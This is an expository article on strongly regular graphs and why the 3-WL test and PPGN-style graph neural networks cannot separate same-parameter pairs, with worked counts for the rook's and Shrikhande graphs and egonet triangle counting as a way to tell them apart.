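# Strongly regular graphs, the 3-WL test, and the subgraph methods that separate them

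## Strongly regular graphs and the Weisfeiler-Leman tests

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges, as atoms are joined by bonds in a molecule. In a strongly regular graph, all vertices have the same number of neighbours, all pairs of adjacent vertices have the same number of neighbours in common, and so do all pairs of non-adjacent vertices, though the number may differ between the two kinds of pair. Mathematicians have studied these graphs for their own sake since the 1960s. Machine learning researchers use them as hard test cases for graph neural networks, which are models that take a graph as input, because most graph comparison methods that need little computation cannot tell certain pairs of them apart.

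Two graphs are isomorphic when some one-to-one matching between their vertices sends adjacent pairs to adjacent pairs and non-adjacent pairs to non-adjacent pairs. Deciding whether such a matching exists is usually easy in practice with software such as Brendan McKay's nauty, as *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) recounts. In 2016 László Babai gave an algorithm whose worst-case running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial in the number of vertices but far more slowly than an exponential. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) has since lowered this bound.

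Graph neural networks do not run algorithms of that kind. A typical one attaches a list of numbers to each vertex, updates each list a few times using those of nearby vertices, and combines the lists into a single description of the graph, which must not depend on the order of the vertices. If two non-isomorphic graphs get the same description, no later step that works from the description can treat them differently, as Yang points out in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (2026). Researchers therefore measure these networks against the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) tests, a family of simpler isomorphism tests that also proceed by repeated updates. If a test gives two graphs different outputs, they are not isomorphic, but it can also give equal outputs to non-isomorphic graphs. A test separates two non-isomorphic graphs if it gives them different outputs,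 and otherwise it ties on them.

### Four parameters

The neighbourhood graph of a vertex v consists of v's neighbours and the edges among them. The egonet of v adds v and its edges. An h-hop egonet contains every vertex within distance h of v and all the edges among them.

A strongly regular graph, written srg(n, k, λ, μ), has n vertices, each with k neighbours. Any two adjacent vertices share exactly λ neighbours, and any two distinct non-adjacent vertices share exactly μ. The 5-cycle is an srg(5, 2, 0, 1) because each vertex has two neighbours, adjacent vertices share none, and non-adjacent vertices share one. Each of its neighbourhood graphs is two vertices with no edge, each egonet is a path on three vertices, and each 2-hop egonet is the whole cycle.

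Some graphs satisfy the definition trivially, such as disjoint unions of complete graphs of equal size. The web page *Strongly regular graphs* calls these "boring" and excludes them and their complements by requiring 0 < μ < k. Only four strongly regular graphs on at most 12 vertices meet this requirement, and the smallest is the 5-cycle.

The four numbers constrain one another. Fix a vertex v and count the edges that run between its neighbours and its non-neighbours. Each neighbour u of v has k edges. One of them goes to v, and λ go to other neighbours of v, since those are exactly the vertices that u and v have in common. That leaves k − λ − 1 edges going outward from each of the k neighbours. Now count from the outside. There are n − k − 1 non-neighbours of v, and each shares μ neighbours with v, so each sends μ edges inward. Both counts are of the same edges, hence

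k(k − λ − 1) = (n − k − 1)μ.

For the 5-cycle, both sides equal 2. The equation is necessary but not sufficient. The parameters (21, 10, 4, 5) satisfy it, with both sides equal to 50, but no strongly regular graph has these parameters.

A matrix equation holds the whole definition. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 in position (u, v) if u and v are adjacent and a 0 otherwise; let I be the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones. The entry of A² at (u, v) counts the vertices w adjacent to both u and v. This is k when u = v, λ when u and v are adjacent, and μ when they are distinct and non-adjacent. The matrix J − I − A has its ones exactly at the non-adjacent pairs, so

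A² = kI + λA + μ(J − I − A).

This equation forces any two graphs with equal parameters to have the same spectrum, the list of eigenvalues of A with their multiplicities. The all-ones vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue k, because every row of A contains k ones. A is symmetric, so the remaining eigenvectors can be taken perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and J sends every such vector to zero. Apply the matrix equation to one of them, with eigenvalue θ, and what remains is

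θ² − (λ − μ)θ − (k − μ) = 0.

This quadratic has two distinct roots, r and s. If r occurs f times and s occurs g times, then f + g = n − 1. The diagonal of A is all zeros, so the eigenvalues add up to zero, and k + fr + gs = 0. These two linear equations fix f and g, so n, k, λ and μ determine the whole spectrum. For srg(16, 6, 2, 2), the quadratic is θ² = 4, and every graph with these parameters has eigenvalues 6 once, 2 six times and −2 nine times. A method that compares graphs by their eigenvalues alone therefore cannot distinguish strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

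### How many graphs share the same parameters

This matters for telling graphs apart only because the parameters do not always determine the graph, though they often do. *Symmetric Powers of Graphs* tabulates the numbers of strongly regular graphs on up to 36 vertices. The table covers twenty parameter sets if a graph and its complement are counted together. Twelve of these sets have exactly one graph, and the other eight are listed below.

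| Parameters (n, k, λ, μ) | Non-isomorphic graphs |
|---|---|
| (16, 6, 2, 2) | 2 |
| (25, 12, 5, 6) | 15 |
| (26, 10, 3, 4) | 10 |
| (28, 12, 6, 4) | 4 |
| (29, 14, 6, 7) | 41 |
| (35, 16, 6, 8) | 3,854 |
| (36, 14, 4, 6) | 180 |
| (36, 15, 6, 6) | 32,548 |

The 16-vertex pair is the smallest case, as *A graph isomorphism invariant based on neighborhood aggregation* (2023) notes. Beyond 16 vertices, the number of graphs varies widely between parameter sets. On 36 vertices, there is one graph with parameters (36, 10, 4, 2) and 32,548 with (36, 15, 6, 6). The larger family has 529,669,878 pairs to separate, according to *Breaking Hard Isomorphism Benchmarks with DRESS* (2026), by Castrillo Velilla.

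*Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (2020), which uses these families as test data, lists 3,854 graphs for (35, 16, 6, 8) but only 227 for (35, 18, 9, 9). These counts cannot both be right, because the two families must have the same size. The complement of a graph has an edge exactly where the graph has none, and the complement of an srg(n, k, λ, μ) is an srg(n, n − k − 1, n − 2k + μ − 2, n − 2k + λ). The complements of the (35, 16, 6, 8) graphs are therefore the (35, 18, 9, 9) graphs, and two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their complements are.

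There are 3,854 strongly regular graphs with parameters (35, 18, 9, 9). McKay and Spence (2001), in *Classification of regular two-graphs on 36 and 38 vertices*, established this by an exhaustive computer search for the complementary (35, 16, 6, 8) graphs, and *A new construction of strongly regular graphs with parameters of the complement symplectic graph* (2022) gives the same figure directly for (35, 18, 9, 9). In McKay and Spence's paper, 227 is the number of regular two-graphs on 36 vertices, so it was presumably entered in the wrong column at some point. A two-graph is a class of graphs on one vertex set, any two of which differ by a switch, which means choosing some of the vertices and exchanging edges with non-edges between those and the rest. From a regular two-graph on 36 vertices, one can switch until a chosen vertex has no edges, delete it, and obtain a strongly regular graph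 on 35 vertices. Different choices of vertex can give different graphs, which is how 227 two-graphs yield 3,854 strongly regular graphs.

In any srg(n, k, λ, μ), the neighbourhood graph of a vertex has k vertices of degree λ, so for (35, 16, 6, 8) it has 16 vertices of degree 6. McKay and Spence built their graphs by starting from candidates for this neighbourhood graph and extending them. Eigenvalue conditions left 137,668 candidates, further conditions on how a candidate could extend to the remaining vertices cut these to 12,699, and 7,440 of those occur in an actual strongly regular graph. The parameters therefore fix the number of vertices and edges in each neighbourhood graph but allow thousands of different structures, which subgraph methods may be able to detect.

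### Colour refinement and message passing

The simplest Weisfeiler-Leman test is 1-WL, also known as colour refinement. Every vertex starts with the same colour. In each round, every vertex gets a new colour, and two vertices get the same one exactly when they had the same old colour and their neighbours' old colours form the same multiset (a set in which repetitions count). The test stops when a round doesn't split any group of same-coloured vertices, and it outputs the number of vertices of each colour.

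The 1-WL test cannot distinguish a 6-cycle from two separate triangles, although only the 6-cycle is connected. Both graphs have six vertices and six edges. All twelve vertices start with the same colour, say white. Each has two white neighbours, so in the first round all twelve get the same new colour, say grey. In the second round each vertex has two grey neighbours, so no colour class splits and the test stops with six vertices of the same colour in each graph.

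The same argument works for degrees other than two. If every vertex has k neighbours, no round splits the vertices, so 1-WL cannot distinguish two graphs that have the same number of vertices and the same constant degree. This includes strongly regular graphs with equal parameters. 1-WL still identifies almost all graphs, meaning that a uniformly random graph on n vertices differs in its 1-WL output from every graph not isomorphic to it, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. *On a Hierarchy of Spectral Invariants for Graphs* (Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues, 2023) cites this as a known result. The graphs it fails to identify are regular or highly structured.

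1-WL matters for machine learning because it caps the most common kind of graph neural network. A message-passing network keeps a vector h(v) for each vertex v and updates it, layer by layer, by a rule of the form

new h(v) = φ( h(v), f( {{ h(u) : u a neighbour of v }} ) ),

where the double braces stand for a multiset and training determines the functions f and φ. After the last layer a readout function turns the multiset of all vertex vectors into one output for the graph. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that if such a network gives two graphs different outputs, then 1-WL separates them as well.

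The proof is an induction on the layers. Suppose that after t layers, any two vertices with the same colour after t rounds of 1-WL also have the same vector, even if they lie in different graphs. Now take two vertices whose colours agree after t + 1 rounds. By the recolouring rule their colours already agreed after t rounds, and so did the multisets of their neighbours' colours. Their vectors and the multisets of their neighbours' vectors therefore agree too, and f and φ, being functions, return equal results for equal inputs. When 1-WL ties on two graphs, the readout receives the same multiset from both. (The argument needs the vertices to start with equal vectors wherever they start with equal colours. A network that receives a unique identifier for every vertex escapes it.)

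So no message-passing network, whatever its size or training, can tell a 6-cycle from two triangles if the vertices have no features. Many networks separate fewer graphs than 1-WL does. The functions f and φ correspond to the recolouring step in 1-WL, as *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains, but they can send different inputs to the same output. For example, a network that takes the average or maximum over neighbours cannot distinguish a vertex whose neighbours have colours a and b from one whose neighbours have colours a, a, b and b, while a network that takes the sum can. Xu and colleagues showed that a network whose update and readout functions are all injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, separates everything that 1-WL does, given enough layers. They used sums to build such a network, the Graph Isomorphism Network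 (GIN).

### Colouring pairs of vertices

A stronger test colours pairs. The folklore test on pairs, 2-FWL, gives a colour to every ordered pair (u, v) of vertices, including the pairs with u = v. At the start there are three colours, for pairs that are equal, adjacent and non-adjacent. Write cₜ(u, v) for the colour of the pair after t rounds, and V for the set of vertices. The update rule is

cₜ₊₁(u, v) = ( cₜ(u, v), {{ ( cₜ(u, w), cₜ(w, v) ) : w ∈ V }} ).

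For each pair (u, v), the test goes through every vertex w in the graph, records the colour of (u, w) together with the colour of (w, v), and collects these pairs of colours in a multiset. The output is again the number of vertex pairs of each colour.

One round separates the two triangles from the 6-cycle. Two adjacent vertices in a triangle have the third corner as their only common neighbour, so the couple (adjacent, adjacent) occurs once in their multiset. In the 6-cycle, two adjacent vertices have no common neighbour, so the couple never occurs. Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants*, find that, for the same two graphs, the round ends with three colours for the triangles (same vertex, same triangle, different triangles) and four for the 6-cycle, one for each of the distances 0, 1, 2 and 3.

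The test depends on keeping the colours of (u, w) and (w, v) paired for each w. Another test on pairs collects the colours of all the (u, w) in one multiset and the colours of all the (w, v) in a second, so it loses track of which colours came from the same w. In the example, this test gives every pair in either graph the same two multisets, each containing one "equal", two "adjacent" and three "non-adjacent", so it can't distinguish the graphs. In general, colouring pairs in this looser way distinguishes no more graphs than colouring single vertices.

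### Which test is 3-WL?

Both kinds of test exist for tuples of every length k, and authors number them differently. In graph learning, k-WL usually means the looser kind, which colours k-tuples, replaces one entry at a time, and keeps a separate multiset for each position. The folklore kind, k-FWL, replaces each of the k entries in turn with the same vertex w and keeps the k resulting colours together. The looser test (k+1)-WL is as strong as k-FWL.

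| Name in graph learning | Separates the same graphs as | What the leaner version colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | 2-WL | vertices |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | ordered pairs |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | ordered triples |

For k ≥ 3, k-WL and (k − 1)-FWL distinguish the same graphs once both have finished running, but they are not equivalent round by round. Huang and Villar know of no proof of this equivalence that uses only the two update rules. The standard proof is indirect and shows that both tests distinguish exactly the graphs that some logical formula with counting and at most k variables distinguishes.

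Outside graph learning, many authors call the folklore test simply "k-WL". The "2-WL" of Arvind and colleagues has exactly the update rule displayed above, so it is the 3-WL of the machine-learning papers. They report that graphs that 2-WL cannot distinguish always have the same spectrum. This is true of 2-FWL but not of the 2-WL in the table, which cannot distinguish the 6-cycle from two triangles even though the 6-cycle has eigenvalue 2 once and the two triangles have it twice. Mixed usage causes errors. Castrillo Velilla writes that 2-WL succeeds on some families of strongly regular graphs and fails on others. If success means separating two graphs with the same parameters, this is false under both numberings, because 2-WL in the graph-learning sense is no stronger than 1-WL, and a short induction on the rounds of 2-FWL shows that it cannot separate any such pair either.

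From here on, 3-WL has its graph-learning meaning. It separates the same graphs as 2-FWL, so every argument about it can use pairs and the rule above instead of triples.

### Networks that match 3-WL

Neural networks can reach this level by storing a vector for each pair of vertices. The best-known example is PPGN, introduced in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2019). Its input is an n × n table with a vector in each cell, or equivalently a stack of n × n matrices. Each block applies small neural networks to every cell separately to produce two new stacks, multiplies each matrix in one stack by the matching matrix in the other, and appends the products to the original table.

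Matrix multiplication lets a PPGN carry out the 2-FWL rule. The entry of a product PQ at (u, v) is the sum, over all w, of P(u, w) · Q(w, v), so it combines what the table holds for (u, w) and (w, v) for the same w. Sums of this kind can record a whole multiset. To show this, Maron and colleagues use the fact that a finite list of power sums determines a multiset of vectors. Each power sum multiplies together powers of a vector's entries and adds the results over the multiset, and the list covers every combination of powers up to a certain degree. When each vector encodes a pair of colours, each of these products splits into a factor from (u, w) and a factor from (w, v), so a matrix product can sum them over w. The small networks only have to approximate the factors. So for any two graphs that 3-WL separates, some PPGN separates them too. A very simple PPGN separates the 6-cycle from the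 two triangles by computing A³ and adding up the diagonal, which counts closed walks of length three and gives 0 for the cycle and 12 for the triangles.

However, PPGN cannot distinguish any graphs that 3-WL cannot. After each block, every cell of the table depends only on the pair's previous contents and on the multiset of couples over w, so the induction that bounds message-passing networks by 1-WL also works with pairs in place of vertices.

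PPGN needs more memory than a message-passing network. It stores n² vectors, however few edges the graph has, while a message-passing network stores n, one per vertex. Its running time per block grows as n³. PPGN still needs much less memory and time than an earlier design by Morris and colleagues that works on sets of three vertices. Maron and colleagues put that design's memory at order n³ and its time at order n⁴. For a graph with a thousand vertices, a message-passing network stores a thousand vectors, PPGN stores a million, and the three-vertex design stores about 166 million.

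## Why 3-WL cannot separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters

3-WL cannot separate two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. The proof uses 2-FWL, which colours pairs of vertices and separates the same graphs as 3-WL. A counting argument shows that 2-FWL never refines its three initial colours on these graphs, so it cannot tell them apart.

### Counting the third vertex

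For two adjacent vertices u and v in an srg(n, k, λ, μ), the first-round colours of (u, w) and (w, v) show only whether the vertices in each pair are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. It is therefore enough to count how many of the n vertices w give each combination of colours.

When u and v are adjacent, they have λ common neighbours. Each has k neighbours in total, including the other, so k − 1 − λ other vertices are adjacent to u but not v, and the same number are adjacent to v but not u. Of the n vertices in the graph, this leaves n − 2k + λ, excluding u and v, that are adjacent to neither.

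A non-adjacent pair (u, v) has μ common neighbours instead of λ, and v is not a neighbour of u, so k − μ vertices are adjacent to u only. For an equal pair (u, u), there are k neighbours and n − k − 1 non-neighbours. The table gives all the counts and their values for the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2).

| Third vertex w | Equal pair | Adjacent pair | Non-adjacent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| u or v itself | 1 | 2 | 2 |
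| another vertex, adjacent to both | k = 6 | λ = 2 | μ = 2 |
| another vertex, adjacent to u only | 0 | k − 1 − λ = 3 | k − μ = 4 |
| another vertex, adjacent to v only | 0 | k − 1 − λ = 3 | k − μ = 4 |
| another vertex, adjacent to neither | n − k − 1 = 9 | n − 2k + λ = 6 | n − 2 − 2k + μ = 4 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Every entry depends only on the parameters, so it is the same for every adjacent pair in every graph with these parameters.

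The rest of the proof is by induction on the rounds. Let G and H be strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. Each pair of vertices is one of three types: equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. Suppose that after t rounds, any two pairs of the same type, from either graph, have the same colour. This is true at the start. In the next round, all adjacent pairs in both graphs have the same old colour and, by the table, the same multiset, so they again get the same colour. The same holds for equal pairs and for non-adjacent pairs. Both graphs have n equal pairs, nk adjacent pairs and n(n − k − 1) non-adjacent pairs (16, 96 and 144 in the example), so the test returns the same output for both after any number of rounds.

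*Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021) gives this proof in full, with a small error. For an adjacent pair u, v, it gives k − λ vertices adjacent to u only, which counts v twice, and n − 2 − 2k + λ adjacent to neither. The errors cancel, so the column still adds up to n. The conclusion still holds because the incorrect counts depend only on the parameters.

So 3-WL cannot separate any two of the 32,548 strongly regular graphs with parameters (36, 15, 6, 6), and neither can any PPGN, regardless of its size or training.

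Fürer (2017), in *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm*, describes strongly regular graphs as the ones on which the test stops right after assigning the initial colours. This is nearly a definition, because if the first round splits none of the three colours, then all vertices have the same number of neighbours, and the number of common neighbours of two distinct vertices depends only on whether they are adjacent. On other graphs the colours can keep splitting for many rounds, but *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* (2026) proves that the number of rounds is at most a constant multiple of n.

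The argument extends to distance-regular graphs, in which the number of vertices at distance i from u and distance j from v depends only on i, j and the distance between u and v. On such a graph, 2-FWL ends with one colour per distance. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues, 2018) points out that 2-FWL cannot separate two distance-regular graphs with the same intersection array, the list of numbers that replaces the four parameters.

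### Graphs whose parameters differ

3-WL separates strongly regular graphs with different parameters. If n or k differs, the graphs start with different numbers of equal or adjacent pairs. If n and k agree, the equation k(k − λ − 1) = (n − k − 1)μ implies that λ and μ both differ, so one round is enough.

For example, the graph whose vertices are the 36 pairs of nine points, with two vertices adjacent when their pairs share a point, is strongly regular with parameters (36, 14, 7, 4). This graph and any of the 180 graphs with parameters (36, 14, 4, 6) both start with 36 equal, 504 adjacent and 756 non-adjacent ordered pairs of vertices. In the first round, (adjacent, adjacent) occurs seven times in the multiset of an adjacent pair in the first graph and four times in the second, so the new colours differ.

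A program that handles each graph separately and renames the colours 1, 2 and 3 after each round will wrongly return identical results for the two graphs, because no colour class splits in either. Fürer uses this case to explain why a program must either colour both graphs together or keep the definition of each colour, including the definitions from the last round, in which no class splits.

### The same proof with matrices

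Write B for J − I − A, so that the matrix equation for strongly regular graphs reads A² = kI + λA + μB. Since AJ = JA = kJ and J² = nJ, it follows that

AB = BA = (k − 1 − λ)A + (k − μ)B,

B² = (n − k − 1)I + (n − 2k + λ)A + (n − 2 − 2k + μ)B.

The coefficients of all three products are the entries of the table because the entry of AB at (u, v), for example, counts the vertices w that are adjacent to u and non-adjacent to v. The products are again combinations of I, A and B, so the set of all such combinations is closed under matrix multiplication. It is also closed under entrywise multiplication, since I, A and B have their ones in different places. The combinations of I, A and J form the same set.

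A set of matrices with these properties is a coherent algebra if it also contains I and J and is closed under transposition. For any graph, the final colours of 2-FWL correspond to the smallest coherent algebra that contains A, as *An infinite family of intransitive directed strongly regular graphs* (2026) explains. The number of colours is the graph's coherent rank. *The coherent rank of a graph with three eigenvalues* (2024) gives this rank as 2 for complete and empty graphs on at least two vertices and 3 for strongly regular graphs. Bose in statistics and Higman in algebra discovered the structures behind these algebras independently of Weisfeiler and Leman.

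*Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Balcilar, Héroux and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem by Geerts that 3-WL cannot separate two graphs exactly when every formula of a certain kind, computed from A, gives the same number for both. These formulas may use matrix and entrywise multiplication, transposition, the trace (the sum of the diagonal), the all-ones vector, and placing a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. On a strongly regular graph, every matrix such a formula produces is a combination of I, A and B, and every vector is a multiple of the all-ones vector. The coefficients depend only on the parameters, so the final number is the same for any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

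One example is a pair of graphs with four neighbours at every vertex and the same spectrum. Let A be the adjacency matrix and ⊙ the entrywise product. The sum of the squared row sums of (A ⊙ A²)² is 6,032 for one graph and 5,872 for the other, so 3-WL separates them. In a strongly regular graph, A² has the value λ at every adjacent pair, so A ⊙ A² = λA and the sum is nλ⁴k⁴ for every graph with the same parameters.

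Vertices with the same colour are not necessarily related by a symmetry of the graph. *An infinite family of intransitive directed strongly regular graphs* constructs directed strongly regular graphs in which all vertices keep the same colour, although some of these graphs have no symmetry except the identity.

### What the parameters fix

Many familiar quantities, such as the number of triangles, are therefore the same for all graphs with the same parameters. The neighbourhood graph of a vertex has k vertices of degree λ, hence kλ/2 edges, and each of these edges forms a triangle with the vertex. Summing over all n vertices counts every triangle three times, so the graph has nkλ/6 triangles. A graph with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2) has 6 triangles at each vertex and 32 in total.

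For 4-cycles, look at opposite corners. Two vertices with c common neighbours are opposite corners of c(c − 1)/2 different 4-cycles, and each 4-cycle has two pairs of opposite corners. There are nk/2 unordered adjacent pairs with c = λ and n(n − k − 1)/2 unordered non-adjacent pairs with c = μ, so the number of 4-cycles is

( nkλ(λ − 1) + n(n − k − 1)μ(μ − 1) ) / 8.

The 16-vertex parameters give (192 + 288)/8 = 60 cycles of length four. Fürer writes this sum over the edges, but it must also include the non-adjacent pairs. The 48 edges alone would give 24, whereas the paper's table of cycle counts lists 60.

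Strongly regular graphs with the same parameters also have the same number of spanning trees (sets of edges that connect all the vertices without forming a cycle). Arvind and colleagues prove this for any graphs that 3-WL cannot distinguish, using Kirchhoff's theorem, which gives the number in terms of eigenvalues. For the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2), the number is (6 − 2)⁶ · (6 + 2)⁹ / 16 = 2³⁵, or about 34 billion.

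### Which patterns 3-WL can count

For strongly regular graphs, one can work out such counts case by case. There is also a general answer to which small graphs, or patterns, 3-WL can count. 3-WL can count a pattern if any two graphs it cannot distinguish contain the same number of copies of that pattern. Copies need not be induced, so the vertices of a copy may have extra edges between them.

The explanation uses treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree decomposition covers the graph with sets of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree so that every edge lies inside some bag and the bags containing any given vertex are connected within the tree. Its width is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any tree decomposition. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, a cycle has 2 and a 4-clique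 has 3. A graph has treewidth at most 2 exactly when no sequence of deletions and edge contractions turns it into a 4-clique.

A homomorphism maps the vertices of a pattern to the vertices of a graph so that edges go to edges, though several vertices may go to the same place. 3-WL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every pattern of treewidth at most 2 has the same number of homomorphisms into both. In *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, Lanzinger and Barceló (2023) credit this theorem to Dvořák and its later rediscovery to Dell and colleagues.

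Two patterns on four vertices show why 3-WL can count some patterns but not others. In a homomorphism from a 4-cycle with one chord, the ends of the chord go to adjacent vertices u and v. Each of the other two vertices can go to any common neighbour of u and v, independently of the other, so the number of homomorphisms is the sum of A(u, v) · A²(u, v)² over all ordered pairs, which is nkλ² in a strongly regular graph. In a 4-clique, the last two vertices must also be adjacent to each other. The number of common neighbours does not show which of them are adjacent, and pair colours add no further information here.

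Counting copies of a pattern from homomorphism counts requires subtracting the maps that merge vertices. Lovász showed that the number of copies is a fixed combination of homomorphism counts, one for each graph that can result from merging non-adjacent vertices of the pattern. The largest treewidth among these graphs, including the pattern itself, is the pattern's hereditary treewidth. Arvind and colleagues proved that 3-WL can count copies of every pattern whose hereditary treewidth is at most 2, but left the converse open. Neuen (2023) proved the converse in *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width*, showing that for every other pattern there are two graphs that 3-WL cannot distinguish but that contain different numbers of copies.

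Arvind and colleagues also give a test one can do by hand. If the vertices of the pattern can be divided into four groups with an edge between every two groups, 3-WL cannot count the pattern. Four groups make six pairs, so such a pattern needs at least six edges, and 3-WL can count every pattern with five or fewer.

A cycle that passes the test corresponds to a closed walk on a 4-clique, with one corner per group, that uses all six edges. Each corner has three edges, an odd number, so the walk must repeat at least two edges, and the cycle has at least eight. 3-WL can therefore count cycles of up to seven vertices but not longer ones. Fürer had already shown that it can count cycles of up to six vertices, and left seven open. An open walk needs to repeat only one edge, so a path that passes the test has at least seven edges and eight vertices, and the limit for counting paths is also seven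 vertices.

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, the two graphs with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2), show that these limits are sharp. The vertices of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, and two squares are adjacent when they share a row or column. Both graphs have 288 cycles of length five, 1,248 of length six and 4,032 of length seven.

| Pattern | Largest that 3-WL can count | Next size up | Copies in the rook's graph | Copies in the Shrikhande graph |
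|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | 3 vertices | 4 vertices | 8 | 0 |
| Cycle | 7 vertices | 8 vertices | 11,952 | 11,688 |
| Path | 7 vertices | 8 vertices | 275,616 | 274,560 |
| Disjoint edges | 5 edges | 6 edges | 96,000 | 95,872 |

The differences in the lower rows come from the 4-cliques. In the combination of homomorphism counts for six disjoint edges, only the 4-clique term can differ between the two graphs. Each 4-clique contributes 16 copies, so eight of them account for the whole difference of 128.

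In graphs with no short cycles, 3-WL can count longer ones. According to Arvind and colleagues, if two graphs have shortest cycles of length g and 3-WL cannot distinguish them, they have equally many cycles of every length up to 2g + 1. Since 3-WL cannot distinguish strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, any two such graphs with 4-cycles but no triangles have equally many 8-cycles and equally many 9-cycles.

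The 4-clique is the smallest clique and the only four-vertex pattern that 3-WL cannot count, because all other four-vertex patterns have at most five edges. 3-WL also cannot detect whether a graph contains a 4-clique, because it cannot distinguish one graph with eight 4-cliques from another with none.

The limit is tighter for induced copies, whose vertices have no edges between them beyond those in the pattern. Lanzinger and Barceló proved that 3-WL can count induced copies of a pattern exactly when the pattern has at most three vertices. Both classifications still hold when vertices and edges carry labels, as in molecular graphs. For example, the 16-vertex rook's graph and Shrikhande graph each contain 60 copies of the 4-cycle, but 36 are induced in the rook's graph and only 12 in the Shrikhande graph.

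## The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph: counting triangles inside egonets

The two strongly regular graphs with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2) are the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. 3-WL cannot distinguish them, but the neighbours of a single vertex are enough to tell them apart. The six neighbours of any vertex form two separate triangles in the rook's graph and a 6-cycle in the Shrikhande graph.

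### Building the two graphs

In the rook's graph, two squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard are adjacent when they share a row or column. Each square has three others in its row and three in its column, so it has six neighbours. The common neighbours of two adjacent squares are the other two squares in the row or column they share, so λ = 2. Two non-adjacent squares are opposite corners of a rectangle, and their common neighbours are its other two corners, so μ = 2.

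The Shrikhande graph, which S. S. Shrikhande discovered in 1959, has the same sixteen positions but a different rule. Write each position as a pair (x, y) of numbers from 0 to 3 and calculate modulo 4, so that 3 + 1 = 0. Two positions are adjacent when their difference is one of the six steps

±(1, 0), ±(0, 1), ±(1, 1).

On a board whose opposite edges are joined, a piece that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The piece moves one square along a row, a column or one fixed diagonal direction.

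The common neighbours of (0, 0) and another position d are the steps s for which d − s is also a step. For d = (1, 0), which is adjacent to (0, 0), the common neighbours are (1, 1) and (0, −1), which add up to (1, 0). For d = (2, 0), which is not adjacent, they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because 1 + 1 and −1 − 1 both equal 2 modulo 4. Each of the other thirteen positions also has two common neighbours with (0, 0). Adjacency depends only on differences, so the counts are the same from every starting vertex, and again λ = μ = 2.

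In the rook's graph, the neighbours of a vertex v are the three other squares in its row and the three in its column. Squares in the same group are adjacent to one another, but no square in one group shares a row or column with a square in the other. The neighbourhood graph of v is therefore two disjoint triangles.

In the Shrikhande graph, the neighbours of (0, 0) are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1). In this order, each differs from the next by one of the six steps, and so does the last from the first, which gives six edges. The neighbourhood graph has exactly kλ/2 = 6 edges, so these are all of its edges and it is a 6-cycle.

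The neighbours of each vertex form two disjoint triangles in the rook's graph and a 6-cycle in the Shrikhande graph. 1-WL cannot distinguish these neighbourhood graphs, but 3-WL can, although it cannot distinguish the whole graphs. Counting the triangles among a vertex's neighbours is also enough, since there are two in the rook's graph and none in the Shrikhande graph.

### Which triangles to count

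The number of triangles through a vertex does not separate the two graphs, since it is kλ/2 = 6 at every vertex of both.

The egonet of v also contains any triangles formed entirely by v's neighbours. There are two of these in each egonet of the rook's graph and none in the Shrikhande graph, so the egonets contain 8 and 6 triangles respectively. The rook's egonet consists of two 4-cliques that share only v and contain four triangles each. The Shrikhande egonet is a wheel with v at the hub and six spokes, and its only triangles are the six formed by adjacent spokes.

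The same reasoning works for any strongly regular graph. A triangle among the neighbours of v forms a 4-clique together with v, and every 4-clique containing v arises in this way exactly once. Write q(v) for the number of 4-cliques that contain v. Then

triangles in the egonet of v = kλ/2 + q(v).

The parameters fix the first term, so comparing egonets by their triangles amounts to comparing vertices by their 4-cliques.

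We can check this against the whole graph by summing the formula over all vertices. Each 4-clique is counted once at each of its four vertices, so the total is nkλ/2 plus four times the number of 4-cliques. The rook's graph has eight 4-cliques, the four rows and the four columns, which gives 96 + 32 = 128, or 8 for each of the 16 vertices. The Shrikhande graph has none, which gives 96, or 6 per vertex.

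| At each vertex v | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood graph | two triangles | 6-cycle |
| Edges in the egonet | 12 | 12 |
| Triangles through v | 6 | 6 |
| 4-cliques containing v | 2 | 0 |
| Triangles in the egonet | 8 | 6 |

A blog post by X (2021), then called Twitter, states that each vertex of the rook's graph is in exactly one 4-clique. The correct number is two, one formed by its row and one by its column.

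Counting egonet triangles cannot separate the graphs in some families. If λ is 0 or 1, each neighbour of a vertex v is adjacent to at most one other neighbour of v, so the neighbours form no triangles and q(v) = 0 for every v.

Some recent methods use only triangles through a vertex or an edge, and they cannot distinguish this pair. *Message Passing on the Edge* (Barceló, Jogl and colleagues, 2025) colours the edges of a graph instead of its vertices, with one colour for each direction. The new colour of (u, v) depends on its old colour, the colours of the edges at u and at v, and the pair of colours on (u, y) and (v, y) for each common neighbour y. This test is stronger than 1-WL and separates the 6-cycle from two triangles in one round.

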